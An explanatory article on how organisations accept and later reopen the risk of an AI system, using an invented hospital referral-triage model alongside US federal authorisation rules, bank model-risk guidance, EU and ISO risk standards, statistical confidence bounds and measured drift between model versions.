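# Accepting the risk of an AI system, and reopening that decision when its behaviour changes

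## What does an organisation decide when it approves an AI system?

Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a named person or body to proceed with a stated residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. Organisations have long made such decisions about machinery, medicines and ordinary software. They now also make them about AI systems, such as programs that sort letters, draft medical notes, answer customers or carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Risk acceptance is usually part of an authorisation, a formal decision that staff may use a particular AI system for a particular purpose, often with conditions.

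Nobody can test an AI system in every situation in which it will be used, so whoever approves one relies on evidence about a particular version, setting and period. Afterwards the supplier updates the model, staff find new uses for it, and different people come to depend on it. The approval stays on file through these changes but may no longer describe the system in use.

In this invented example, a hospital uses a supplier's language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write prose) to flag urgent referral letters, in which family doctors ask a specialist to see a patient. The hospital receives 500 letters a day, of which 25 are urgent. Staff read the flagged letters first and leave the rest in the ordinary queue. In testing, the model missed 12 of 600 urgent letters, or 2%. The hospital accepts a miss rate of up to 4%.

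The 2% miss rate is the baseline, the behaviour measured at approval, with which the hospital compares later behaviour. The 4% is the acceptance criterion, the limit that residual risk must meet before the hospital allows use, which can be stated in numbers or words. With 25 urgent letters a day, the system misses one every two days on average at 2%. At 4% it would miss an average of one a day, which someone at the hospital has agreed to accept.

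### Risk before and after safeguards

NIST's *Manage*, part of a playbook of voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. That is enough for ranking risks, but it hides where a safeguard acts. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, splits the expected loss from a failure into three factors:

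expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given the failure) × average severity of that harm

*R-BED* is one independent researcher's proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether it improves decisions, though the formula is elementary probability. At the hospital, the failure is a missed letter, and the harm is a patient getting worse while waiting. The 2% measures only the first factor, while the second depends largely on the length of the ordinary queue. If the queue grows from two weeks to ten, the same 2% failure rate leads to more harm, even though every number in the model's test report is still correct.

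Inherent risk is the potential for harm before counting any safeguards. If a nurse skims the unflagged letters every evening, the residual risk falls but the inherent risk stays the same, and Srivastava would set the strictness of the rules by the inherent risk. The nurse would not count as a safeguard until the hospital had planted some urgent letters in the pile, at a normal workload, and seen how many the nurse caught, because a tired reader who trusts the model may catch very few.

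Srivastava also recommends that an organisation record residual risk as an upper bound, or state that it has no figure, but never enter zero. Twelve misses in 600 letters give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 3.5% for the true miss rate. The hospital's limit of 4% is just above that range.

### The four responses, and what acceptance requires

NIST lists four responses to a risk: avoid it, reduce it, transfer it or accept it. The hospital could avoid this one by leaving the model out and having people sort every letter, but people also miss urgent cases. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* (Roberts, 2026) cites an earlier series of referrals in which human triage gave too low a priority to roughly one in six truly urgent patients. The hospital could reduce the risk by setting the model to flag more letters, which would give staff more urgent reading. It could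 transfer part of the cost through insurance or a contract under which the supplier pays compensation. Because this doesn't shorten the patient's wait, Srivastava would not let an organisation record it as a reduction in harm. The hospital must either accept the remaining risk or stop using the model.

ISO Guide 73, an international vocabulary of risk management, defines acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk", as quoted in SNIA's *risk acceptance*, a dictionary entry from a data-storage trade association. Because the decision must be informed, a hospital that has never looked at its miss rate is running a risk it has not accepted. The entry adds that accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review, presumably because information goes out of date.

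A record of acceptance therefore needs a named owner. US federal agencies have a formal scheme for this, which NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) says is meant to provide accountability by requiring a senior official to decide whether the risk of operating a system is acceptable. The definition under NIST's *security authorization (to operate)* requires officials to "explicitly accept the risk". Without a name on the record, it is unclear who should be told bad news about the system, and staff who want to switch it off do not know whom to ask.

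The record also needs to give the reason for the decision, so that a successor knows which facts it depended on. The hospital may have accepted a 4% miss rate because its own staff used to miss more than that. If a neighbouring hospital then shows that trained clerks miss 1%, that reason no longer holds, even though the model has not changed. The date matters because it shows which evidence the owner could have seen. Srivastava would add an expiry date, after which the authorisation lapses.

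### What the authorisation covers

It is tempting to think of the hospital as having approved a model. Srivastava argues that deployment decisions concern a configured system, the model together with everything around it that shapes what it does and what happens when it errs. A model with excellent test scores may still have access to a tool that moves money, or sit behind an approval step that reviewers treat as a formality. The hospital's record would need at least these entries:

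| Part of the authorisation | Entry in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier's model, by exact version number |
| Instructions | The text that tells the model what counts as urgent |
| Data sources | Referral letters, and anything else the model can look up |
| Tools | Permission to add a flag to a letter, and nothing more |
| Human checks | Staff read flagged letters first and the rest in queue order |
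| Purpose | Deciding the order of reading; no diagnosis, no refusal of referrals |
| People affected | Patients whose doctors refer them to this hospital |
| Evidence | The test on 600 urgent letters, its date and its result |

Approving a model by name does not always fix its version. A pinned version is one that the customer selects by a fixed identifier and that the supplier promises not to change. An alias is a model name that stays the same when the supplier changes the version it refers to. A hospital that authorises an alias therefore also authorises any version the supplier later assigns to it. The hospital is also exposed to silent updates, which are undisclosed changes by the supplier that alter a running system's behaviour.

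Instructions can matter as much as the model. In July 2026 Roberts gave 23 language models the same 20 constructed referrals to a rheumatology clinic, which treats joint and autoimmune disease, and asked for one of five urgency grades, from "within a day" to "within a year". Each model graded every referral three times under short instructions and three times under longer ones with worked examples. Roberts scored the answers against grades agreed by four rheumatologists. Under the short instructions, larger and more expensive models tended to be more accurate. Under the longer ones, the variance in accuracy between models was about a fifth as large, and neither size nor cost predicted accuracy. The best models matched the specialists on 18 of the 20 cases, but some models still graded cases as less urgent than the specialists had.

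The longer instructions also told the models to ignore pain completely. That may be a defensible way to ration appointments, but a hospital that approves such instructions is approving a policy about pain, and the person signing should know that. The size of Roberts's test also matters for the evidence row. With 20 cases, a single error moves the score by five percentage points, so a test that small could never show that a system meets a 4% limit.

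The purpose row is harder to fill in than it looks. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, gave its staff two general-purpose chat tools for use with patient information. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), it did so without oversight or safeguards for clinical use. Staff had shared 135 prompts, or ready-made instructions, in an internal application, and the inspectors classed 79 of them as clinical, mostly for drafting notes. The VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, and had classed it as "high-impact", a White House budget office label that requires testing before deployment, monitoring and extra human oversight. The VA did not give the chat tools that label, although much of their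 clinical use resembled the scribe's.

VA leaders defended their approach by comparing the chat tools to search engines, putting the responsibility on individual users, and pointing to federal guidance against unnecessary bureaucracy. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool composes new text that can go into a patient's record. The inspectors also searched a safety-reporting system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year and found no mention of AI. AI-related problems could still have gone unidentified, because the system had no category for AI, and an earlier memorandum from the VA Office of Inspector General (2026) had found no formal mechanism for identifying or tracking such risks. Because the VA had no record of what clinical use was permitted, nobody could tell whether staff had gone beyond it. The VA has since agreed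 in principle to define the permitted clinical use, with a target date of April 2027.

### A claim that can become false

Together, the entries in the hospital's record amount to a claim about how this configuration behaves in this setting. As far as anyone could tell, the claim was true on the day of approval, but it can become false without anyone making a decision.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) offers useful notation for how this happens. It uses *e* for a piece of evidence and *X<sub>t</sub>* for the system and its surroundings at time *t*. Valid(*e*, *t*) holds if the evidence is still sound in itself. Applicable(*e*, *X<sub>t</sub>*) holds if the system and its surroundings still meet the conditions on which the evidence depends. The claim needs both to hold. If the hospital discovers that clinicians mislabelled 30 of its 600 test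 letters, the evidence may no longer be valid. If the hospital opens a children's clinic, and the test contained no letters about children, the evidence no longer applies to part of the work. The hospital then no longer knows the model's miss rate, even though the test was sound and the model has not changed.

When inspectors at the VA examined two chat tools, neither could search the web. By the time they published, the VA had reported that web search was on in one of them. Somebody would have to check whether a safety judgement about the tool without web search still held after it was turned on.

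*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls this loss of support "evidence decay". *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) argues that evidence about AI often fails suddenly, for instance when regulations shift or a competing system arrives. A yearly review would suit the gradual loss that "decay" suggests, but a hospital that reviews its approval every January could rely for eleven months on a figure that stopped being true in February.

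The usual remedy is to set triggers in advance. A trigger is an event or measurement that obliges someone to review the authorisation. Reopening means treating the earlier risk acceptance as undecided until its owner confirms, changes or withdraws it. Re-evaluation is the new testing that informs that choice. Drift is a change after approval, from any cause, in how a system behaves or performs. *Beyond Component Testing* argues for writing triggers down because, without them, monitoring can detect drift but leave open whether the approval stands.

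### Developer, deploying organisation, regulator

Several parties take decisions of this kind about the same system, and they are not deciding the same thing.

The developer decides whether a model or product is fit to release. Its tests serve many customers and cannot account for the queue at one hospital. English health care makes the division of work between developer and buyer unusually explicit. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes DCB0129, a standard that requires manufacturers of health software to manage clinical risk, keep safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that they must also give the buyer their clinical safety case report. The report covers the risks, the controls inside the product, and any controls that the manufacturer has passed to the buyer.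 A hospital that never reads it may fail to run a safeguard that the supplier's whole safety argument depends on.

The deploying organisation's decision covers the system as configured and used in its own setting. The companion standard, DCB0160, makes the organisation responsible for assessing how it will use the product and what local risks follow. At RDaSH, an NHS trust in the north of England, the chief executive or the director of health informatics authorises deploying a health IT system and, in doing so, accepts any residual clinical risk on the trust's behalf.

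The regulator, or whichever public body writes the rules, decides which products and uses to permit and what proof to require. It accepts risk across many installations it will never inspect, and its rules also go out of date. The current versions of the two English standards date from 2018, and NHS England concedes they do not adequately address AI. Health bodies need only "have regard to" them for now, although changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to bind both health bodies and IT suppliers. NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* advertises a consultation on revising the standards, which closed on 11 September 2026.

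These decisions can all be reasonable and still leave a gap. The supplier may be right to release a new model that does better for its customers as a whole, and the rules may permit it. But the hospital's 2% figure would then describe a model it no longer runs, and neither the supplier nor the regulator would have measured the new one on the hospital's letters.

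## Who accepts the remaining risk, and how much is acceptable?

The hospital in the example chose its own signatory and its own 4% limit. Many larger institutions work under outside rules or guidance. US federal agencies must have one senior official accept the risk of a computer system. US regulators encourage banks to find experts who can challenge a model's builders, but don't require a named person to accept the remaining risk. Agencies and banks must both still decide for themselves how much risk is too much.

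### One official and one signature

The federal scheme comes from NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), usually called SP 800-37. The White House budget office requires agencies to follow the framework. The senior official who accepts the risk is called the "authorising official".

The system's owner assembles an authorisation package. It contains a summary, plans describing the safeguards, assessors' reports on how well the safeguards work, and a "plan of action and milestones", which lists known weaknesses and how the owner intends to fix them. The authorising official then determines the risk and chooses a response to each weakness. If the owner fixes a weakness, assessors test it again and add the new finding without altering the original result. If the official accepts a weakness, it stays in the report and staff watch for changes in the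 risk. A representative may do much of this analysis, but only the authorising official can accept the risk.

NIST gives the official four possible decisions:

- An authorisation to operate lets the system run.
- A common control authorisation covers safeguards that several systems share, such as the locks on a building.
- An authorisation to use lets one organisation rely on a package that another has already prepared.
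- A denial keeps the system out of use, and if it is already running, the agency must halt it.

An authorisation to operate comes with conditions and normally an expiry date, which the official can change at any time. The official may limit the number of users, restrict the hours of use, require extra logging, or allow only the functions that a live test needs. The hospital's official might authorise three months of use in one clinic, on the condition that a clerk reads every unflagged letter the same day. The official can also rescind an authorisation if the owner breaks its conditions, and NIST lists failure to keep up monitoring as possible grounds.

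"Ongoing authorization" replaces the expiry date with a schedule of reviews. An agency can move to it only after a complete review from scratch, and only if it checks the safeguards often and rigorously enough. The official then signs a new decision. At each review, the official looks at the latest information and either acknowledges the risk again or declares it unacceptable. Some events require an immediate, unscheduled review. Each agency lists its own events, and NIST suggests including new threats, new uses, changes in the supply chain and measurements over a threshold.

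A change of authorising official is also on the list. The new official reads the file and, if satisfied, signs in their own name. Otherwise, they can start a fresh authorisation or set new conditions, without extending the old expiry date. This guards against the common problem of the person who understood the decision leaving and nobody else taking responsibility for it.

NIST warns that ongoing authorisation is impractical unless automated tools do a substantial part of the monitoring. Such tools suit security better than the hospital's problem. A tool can check every night whether a server has the latest security fixes, but someone with clinical knowledge has to read a letter to know whether the model should have flagged it. A hospital that copied the scheme could therefore get daily updates on its servers but learn the model's miss rate only once a quarter.

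In an authorisation to use, the customer organisation considers how old the results are and whether its own setting differs, then accepts the risk for itself. The weakness here is different because the authorisation needs no expiry date, so it depends heavily on the provider reporting significant changes. NIST acknowledges that changes made by outside providers can be hard to detect.

### A second signature for high-impact AI

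SP 800-37 deals with security and privacy, so a letter-sorting model could satisfy every security assessor and still miss one urgent letter in five. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a 2025 memo from the budget office, OMB, therefore adds a separate process for accepting the risk of an AI use. A federal hospital with such a model could need officials to sign off under both processes.

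The memo's strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, the label the VA gave its note-taking tool. OMB defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Before using it, an agency must run tests that reflect expected real-world results. If the supplier won't share the model, the agency can send the model questions and study the answers, or give the supplier test data and ask for the results.

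The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the possible effects on people, and when the agency will reassess it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the person accepting the risk, who signs, but OMB does not give the reviewer a veto.

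After deployment, the agency must monitor for changes in the system, its data and its context, train its operators, and offer human review and appeals where appropriate. If a high-impact use does not meet these minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

NIST wants a senior official to accept an AI system's risk, while OMB wants agencies to let trained officials do so at "the lowest appropriate level", preferably people accountable for the results the AI is meant to improve. Such people know the work and can act quickly, but they may also have targets that depend on keeping the system running, while others bear the harm if it fails. The independent reviewer is the main safeguard against this conflict of interest, which makes the reviewer's lack of a veto more important.

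The minimum practices have two exceptions. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. During a pilot, people should be able to opt out where possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, reassess it after significant changes, and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must publish a summary.

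Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices, and they were still working under the memo that autumn. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) describes August advice from OPM, the government's personnel office, on how the memo applies to recruitment. OPM concluded that AI used to evaluate job applicants is usually not high-impact. It reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work supplies the justification for the decision, so the AI's output is not a "principal basis" for it.

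Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates would escape the safeguards even though it can strongly affect who gets a job. This is a good objection because OPM's argument depends on how thorough the official's review is in practice. OPM's argument would also be weak at the hospital, where the harm comes from letters that the model fails to flag and nobody has yet reviewed.

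Waiver powers have also grown under the Department of Homeland Security's new AI directive, which took effect in September 2026. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on certain uses. Waivers must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions for waiving its own requirements should still apply. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that the directive's waivers need no independent review or public notice and have no expiry date. Without an expiry date or outside scrutiny, a decision to accept a risk is unlikely to be reviewed unless the person responsible for it wants a review.

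Bowman raised another problem with the directive's instruction to share AI models across government. One office may build and review a model for one job, and another may then use it for a different job to which the original analysis does not apply.

### What bank regulators expect, and what they leave out

Banks have used statistical models for decades to score loan applicants and estimate losses. Regulators call the danger of relying on a wrong or misused model "model risk". From 2011 the main American guidance on it was the letter SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 three regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

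A bank first assesses a model's materiality, or how much the model matters. Materiality depends on the model's exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects, and its purpose, such as meeting a regulatory requirement. The bank may only need to list an immaterial model and watch for conditions that would make it material. A material model needs more rigorous oversight, especially if it is complex or has poor inputs.

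The Federal Reserve also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get changes made. These experts need relevant knowledge, enough independence and enough standing in the bank. A junior analyst lacks that standing if managers are free to ignore a flaw the analyst finds.

Validation means finding out whether a model performs as expected and where its limits are. For a loan-scoring model, validators would examine whether its design and assumptions make sense. They would compare its predictions with actual outcomes, for instance by checking whether about 2% of borrowers with a predicted default risk of 2% did default. They would keep checking as customers and markets change. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, but SR 26-2 lets the frequency vary with the model and its use.

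A bank generally validates a model before first using it, but the regulators accept that an urgent business need may justify using it sooner. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and choose controls such as a cap on use or closer monitoring. The guidance sets no deadline for finishing the validation. A cautious bank would set its own, because the pressure to finish tends to fade once a model is in use and seems to work.

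Compared with the federal scheme, the bank guidance places more emphasis on challenging models and less on formally accepting their risk. Banks should make clear who is responsible for each activity, but regulators do not ask a named person to sign for the risk that remains after validation. Each bank sets its own performance thresholds. The guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or unsafe practices.

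SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which composes text or other material, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators excluded them because both are new and changing quickly. It still covers other kinds of AI. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), repeats the exclusion and announces a plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including these two kinds.

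Suppose a bank uses two tools to flag suspicious payments, a conventional statistical classifier and a language model that reads the messages attached to payments. Both feed the same queue of alerts, and a missed fraud costs the same whichever tool misses it. SR 26-2 covers the classifier but not the language model, for which the regulators tell the bank to rely on its own risk management. The bank must therefore decide who will challenge the language model, what test it must pass, whether staff may use it before the test is finished, and who accepts the result.

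The bank could apply SR 26-2 to both tools. Comparing alerts with confirmed frauds would work equally well for either. Examining the language model's design would be harder, because the bank probably cannot see how the supplier built it. The supplier section of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recognises that banks may not get the code, data or methods behind ordinary models they buy, but still expects validation and monitoring. A language model that drafts customer letters would be harder still to check, because there is often no single right answer to compare with its output.

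Some systems are only partly in scope. If a language model reads applicants' payslips and passes their income to a loan-scoring model, the scoring model is in scope, and the quality of its inputs is part of its risk. A validator therefore has good reason to ask how often the language model misreads a payslip.

The exclusion leaves banks without a common standard for the tools whose behaviour is most likely to change after approval, though regulators understandably don't want to set detailed rules for a technology that may look different in a year.

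### Four standards for "acceptable"

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from 2023, also leaves the tolerable level of risk to each organisation. In the accompanying playbook, NIST asks organisations to consider alternatives that do not use AI, then decide whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to go ahead. They should document the residual risk to buyers and users, which NIST defines as the sum of all unmitigated risks. These risks can't literally be added up, because a missed letter and a leaked medical record have no common unit. NIST is now updating the framework. The playbook still lists SR 11-7 as a reference.

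An organisation therefore needs a standard from somewhere else. Four common standards would lead the hospital to different decisions. At a 2% miss rate, the hospital's model misses about 125 urgent letters in a year of 250 working days. Suppose the supplier offers a more sensitive setting that halves the misses but adds 30 letters, or an hour's reading, to the staff's work each day. The supplier could also build a second model to check the first, which would cost €2 million a year and catch perhaps ten more urgent letters.

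Suppose also that the best model a second hospital can get misses 6% of urgent letters, while its own staff miss 12%.

| Standard | May the first hospital stay at 2%? | Must anyone pay for the €2 million check? | May the second hospital use the 6% model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 4% | Yes | No | No |
| As low as reasonably practicable | No, it must change the setting | Probably not | Perhaps, if there is no lower ceiling |
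| ISO 14971, with a 4% criterion | Yes | No | Perhaps, if the benefit outweighs the risk |
| EU AI Act, strict reading | No, the setting must change | Yes | Perhaps, after every feasible reduction |
| EU AI Act, reading based on reasonableness | No, the setting must change | Probably not | Perhaps, after reasonable reductions |

A fixed limit is the easiest standard to check and the hardest to dispute afterwards, which helps when a manager badly wants to keep a system. But nothing except the number counts. The first hospital has no reason to make a cheap improvement, and the second must keep the staff who miss twice as many letters. Developers of the most capable AI models more often state their limits in words.

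"As low as reasonably practicable" comes from British safety law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The more sensitive setting prevents one missed letter every four days, for about four hours of reading. That effort is hard to call grossly disproportionate when the letter may concern a suspected cancer. The second model would cost €200,000 for each letter it caught, which is probably grossly disproportionate.

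Britain's Health and Safety Executive combines this test with ceilings above which it regards a risk as unacceptable in all but exceptional cases. For workers, the ceiling is a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year. A hospital could also set a ceiling for its miss rate, and whether the 6% model was acceptable would then depend on that ceiling.

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, applies to manufacturers, so it would bind the supplier if the model counted as a device. The manufacturer must set its own criteria for acceptable risk, because the standard contains no figures. It then reduces risks through safer design first, protective measures second, and warnings or training third. If a risk still fails the criteria and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer may examine whether the medical benefit outweighs it. The 6% model could be accepted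 on this basis. The case would depend on the 12% figure for staff, so the second hospital would need to measure its own staff rather than rely on a published series from elsewhere.

Under this standard the first hospital's supplier could stop at 2%, but European law on medical devices requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Under that law, the supplier would have to adopt the sensitive setting unless the extra letters slowed the reading of the urgent ones.

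Article 9 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the developer, must eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design, and add other controls where appropriate. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act has separate rules for systems that someone later modifies.

Lawyers disagree about how strict this is. The European Commission's draft required providers to reduce risk "as far as possible". Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), argued that this requirement was unworkable, especially if read narrowly. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which added reasonableness and a weighing of costs and benefits. They also wanted regulators to give detailed guidance and affected people to have a say, because deciding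 which risks are acceptable involves value judgements that a company has no special authority to make.

The strict reading has a precedent in an annex to the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, according to which the same phrase in the medical device directives left no room for economic considerations. On that view, a manufacturer could not stop reducing risk just because it had done what was reasonably practicable.

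The final text of the AI Act partly supports both sides. Parliament wanted residual risk to be "reasonably judged" acceptable, but the final text omits "reasonably". However, Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and it refers to an appropriate balance between measures. On the strict reading, the supplier must build the €2 million check because it is feasible. But flagging all 500 letters every day is also feasible, and it would remove every miss while making the model useless. Some weighing of risk against purpose therefore seems unavoidable, and the disagreement is over how much cost should count.

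### Do 12 misses in 600 meet a 4% limit?

Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand, so even this standard depends on numbers. The hospital's test gave a miss rate of 2%, but a model with a higher true miss rate could have got the same result by chance. The hospital needs to know the highest true rate at which a result this good would not be surprising.

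Suppose the model has the same chance *p* of missing each urgent letter, independently of the others. The chance of 12 or fewer misses in 600 is then:

P(12 or fewer) = the sum, for *k* from 0 to 12, of C(600, *k*) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>600 − *k*</sup>

C(600, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* letters the model misses. A spreadsheet gives these results:

| True miss rate | Chance of 12 or fewer misses |
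|---|---|
| 2% | 58% |
| 3% | 9% |
| 3.2% | 5% |
| 4% | 0.5% |

By convention, the hospital raises *p* until the chance falls to 5%, which happens at about 3.2%. This is the one-sided 95% upper bound, and it is below the 4% limit. The earlier interval of about 1% to 3.5% had a higher upper end because it split the 5% between both ends. Here the whole 5% goes at the upper end, because the hospital only cares whether the model is worse than it looks. The 95% means that over many tests, bounds calculated this way would be too low at most about one time in 20.

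The hospital should write down whether its limit applies to the observed rate or to the upper bound. With 20 misses in 600, the observed rate would be 3.3%, which is under the limit, but the upper bound would be about 4.8%, which is over it. If the limit applies to the upper bound, the model can pass with at most 15 misses.

Suppose a supplier reports no misses in 100 urgent letters. The upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup> equals 0.05, or about 3%. When a test has no failures, dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates this bound. The result would justify saying, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 4%. One miss would have raised the bound to about 4.7%, and the model would have failed.

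Finding no misses in 100 urgent letters would not justify saying that the model never misses, or that it is better than the hospital's. A model with a true miss rate of 2% would get that result about 13% of the time. Nor would the result satisfy a 1% limit, since that would take 299 urgent letters without a miss. The supplier must also report every test. If it tried five models that each missed 4% of urgent letters, there would be about an 8% chance that at least one had no misses in 100, and the supplier could show the hospital only that result.

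The 100 letters must all be urgent. A random 100 letters from the hospital's post would include only about five urgent ones, and no misses in five gives an upper bound of 45% on the miss rate.

All these bounds assume that the test letters are like a random sample of the letters the model will process in use. They also assume that the misses are independent, which may not be true if many letters come from a few doctors who use the same template. Collecting more letters of the same kind would tighten the bound, but it still wouldn't apply to other kinds of letters.

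Suppose 30 of the 600 test letters were handwritten, and the model missed three of them (10%) and nine of the 570 typed letters (1.6%). The overall miss rate of 2% applies when one urgent letter in 20 is handwritten. If the hospital then takes over referrals from an area where doctors still write by hand, and the handwritten share rises to 30%, the expected miss rate rises to about 4.1%, which is over the limit even though the model and its settings haven't changed.

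## How does an AI system's behaviour change after approval?

A shift towards handwritten letters is only one way for drift to begin. It can also start with the supplier, with a new medical guideline, with staff who stop checking, or with notes that the system saves for itself. The cause matters because the obvious check, running the 600 test letters again, reveals only some of these changes:

| What changes | Invented example | Would the old 600-letter test reveal it? |
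|---|---|---|
| The product | The supplier replaces the model | Yes, if the effect is large enough |
| The inputs (input drift) | More doctors write by hand | No |
| The right answer to the same input (concept drift) | A new guideline makes a symptom urgent | Only after clinicians relabel the letters |
| The users | A nurse stops reading the unflagged letters | No |
| An agent's stored memory | Old notes pile up | Only if the test includes those notes |

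### Drift and ordinary randomness

A hospital that sends the same letter to a model twice may get two different answers even if nothing has changed. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives each candidate token *i* a score *z<sub>i</sub>*. Software then turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

P(token *i*) = e<sup>*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*</sup> ÷ the sum of e<sup>*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*</sup> over all candidate tokens *j*

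*T* is the temperature, which controls how often the draw picks a lower-scoring token. Suppose the system is labelling an urgent letter and the only candidate tokens are "urgent", with a score of 2, and "routine", with a score of 0. It answers "urgent" 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 98% of the time at 0.5. Drift would be a change in those probabilities, say from 88% to 70%, and one wrong answer is weak evidence of such a change.

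Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the variation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the scores themselves fluctuate, because a server processes many customers' requests together and the mix affects the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different machines.

Testing an unchanged model twice shows how much its answers normally vary. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put 1,506 opinion-poll questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Two runs of the March 2023 version disagreed on 2.8% of the answers, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of the opinions changed, far more than chance variation between runs would produce.

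Some reports of drift are harder to separate from chance. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. It suggests that the supplier's infrastructure changed without notice, but a single failure could easily be chance. The word "drift" also doesn't always mean that a model has changed. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses it for the ordinary variation in responses when each prompt is repeated 20 or 30 times on unchanged models.

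### A new version of the model

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to an AI product into three layers. The model layer includes the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The system layer includes instructions, safety filters, retrieved documents, tools and the routing of requests. The surface layer covers differences between ways of accessing the same model, such as a chat website and the programming interface that businesses use.

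The best-known measurements of a version change come from Chen and colleagues, who gave the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 the same tasks at a temperature of 0.1:

| Task for GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a number is prime (1,000 numbers) | 84.0% right | 51.1% right |
| Write code that runs exactly as delivered (50 problems) | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with any extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
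| Answer opinion questions | 97.6% answered | 22.1% answered |
| Answer questions it should refuse (100 questions) | 21% answered | 5% answered |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% right | 82.4% right |

GPT-4 got worse at some tasks and better at others, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on the prime-number task rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, so the results don't show a general decline.

The prime-number test caused most of the argument. Its first version contained 500 numbers, all of them prime, and led to headlines such as Confino (2023), *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple…*, which reported a fall in correct answers from 98% to 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that the test measured each version's habit of giving one answer. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that neither version was working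 out the answer. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, which produced the 84% and 51% in the table. Although guessing would give 50%, these results may not rebut Narayanan and Kapoor, because the two sets of composites were different. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from a range where more than half of the composites are even. A model could do very well on Chen and colleagues' test by spotting the easy factors and guessing "prime" for the rest.

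Most of the fall came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the instruction to think step by step. Given that instruction, the March version wrote an average of 638 characters per answer and the June version about four. Without it, the score fell by only 8.6 points, from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June. The coding results support Narayanan and Kapoor more clearly, because the June version wrote correct programs more often but put extra marks around them that stopped them from running.

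For an organisation that has approved a system, a change in behaviour can do as much damage as a loss of ability, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets. It complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, largely because it had started to capitalise the first letter. If the hospital's software looked for "[yes]" and the model wrote "[Yes]", every urgent letter would go into the ordinary queue, even though the model had correctly identified it as urgent.

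Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. On the medical questions, accuracy fell by about four percentage points, but 12.2% of the answers changed. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for this:

*D* = P(the old and new versions give different outcomes for the same request)

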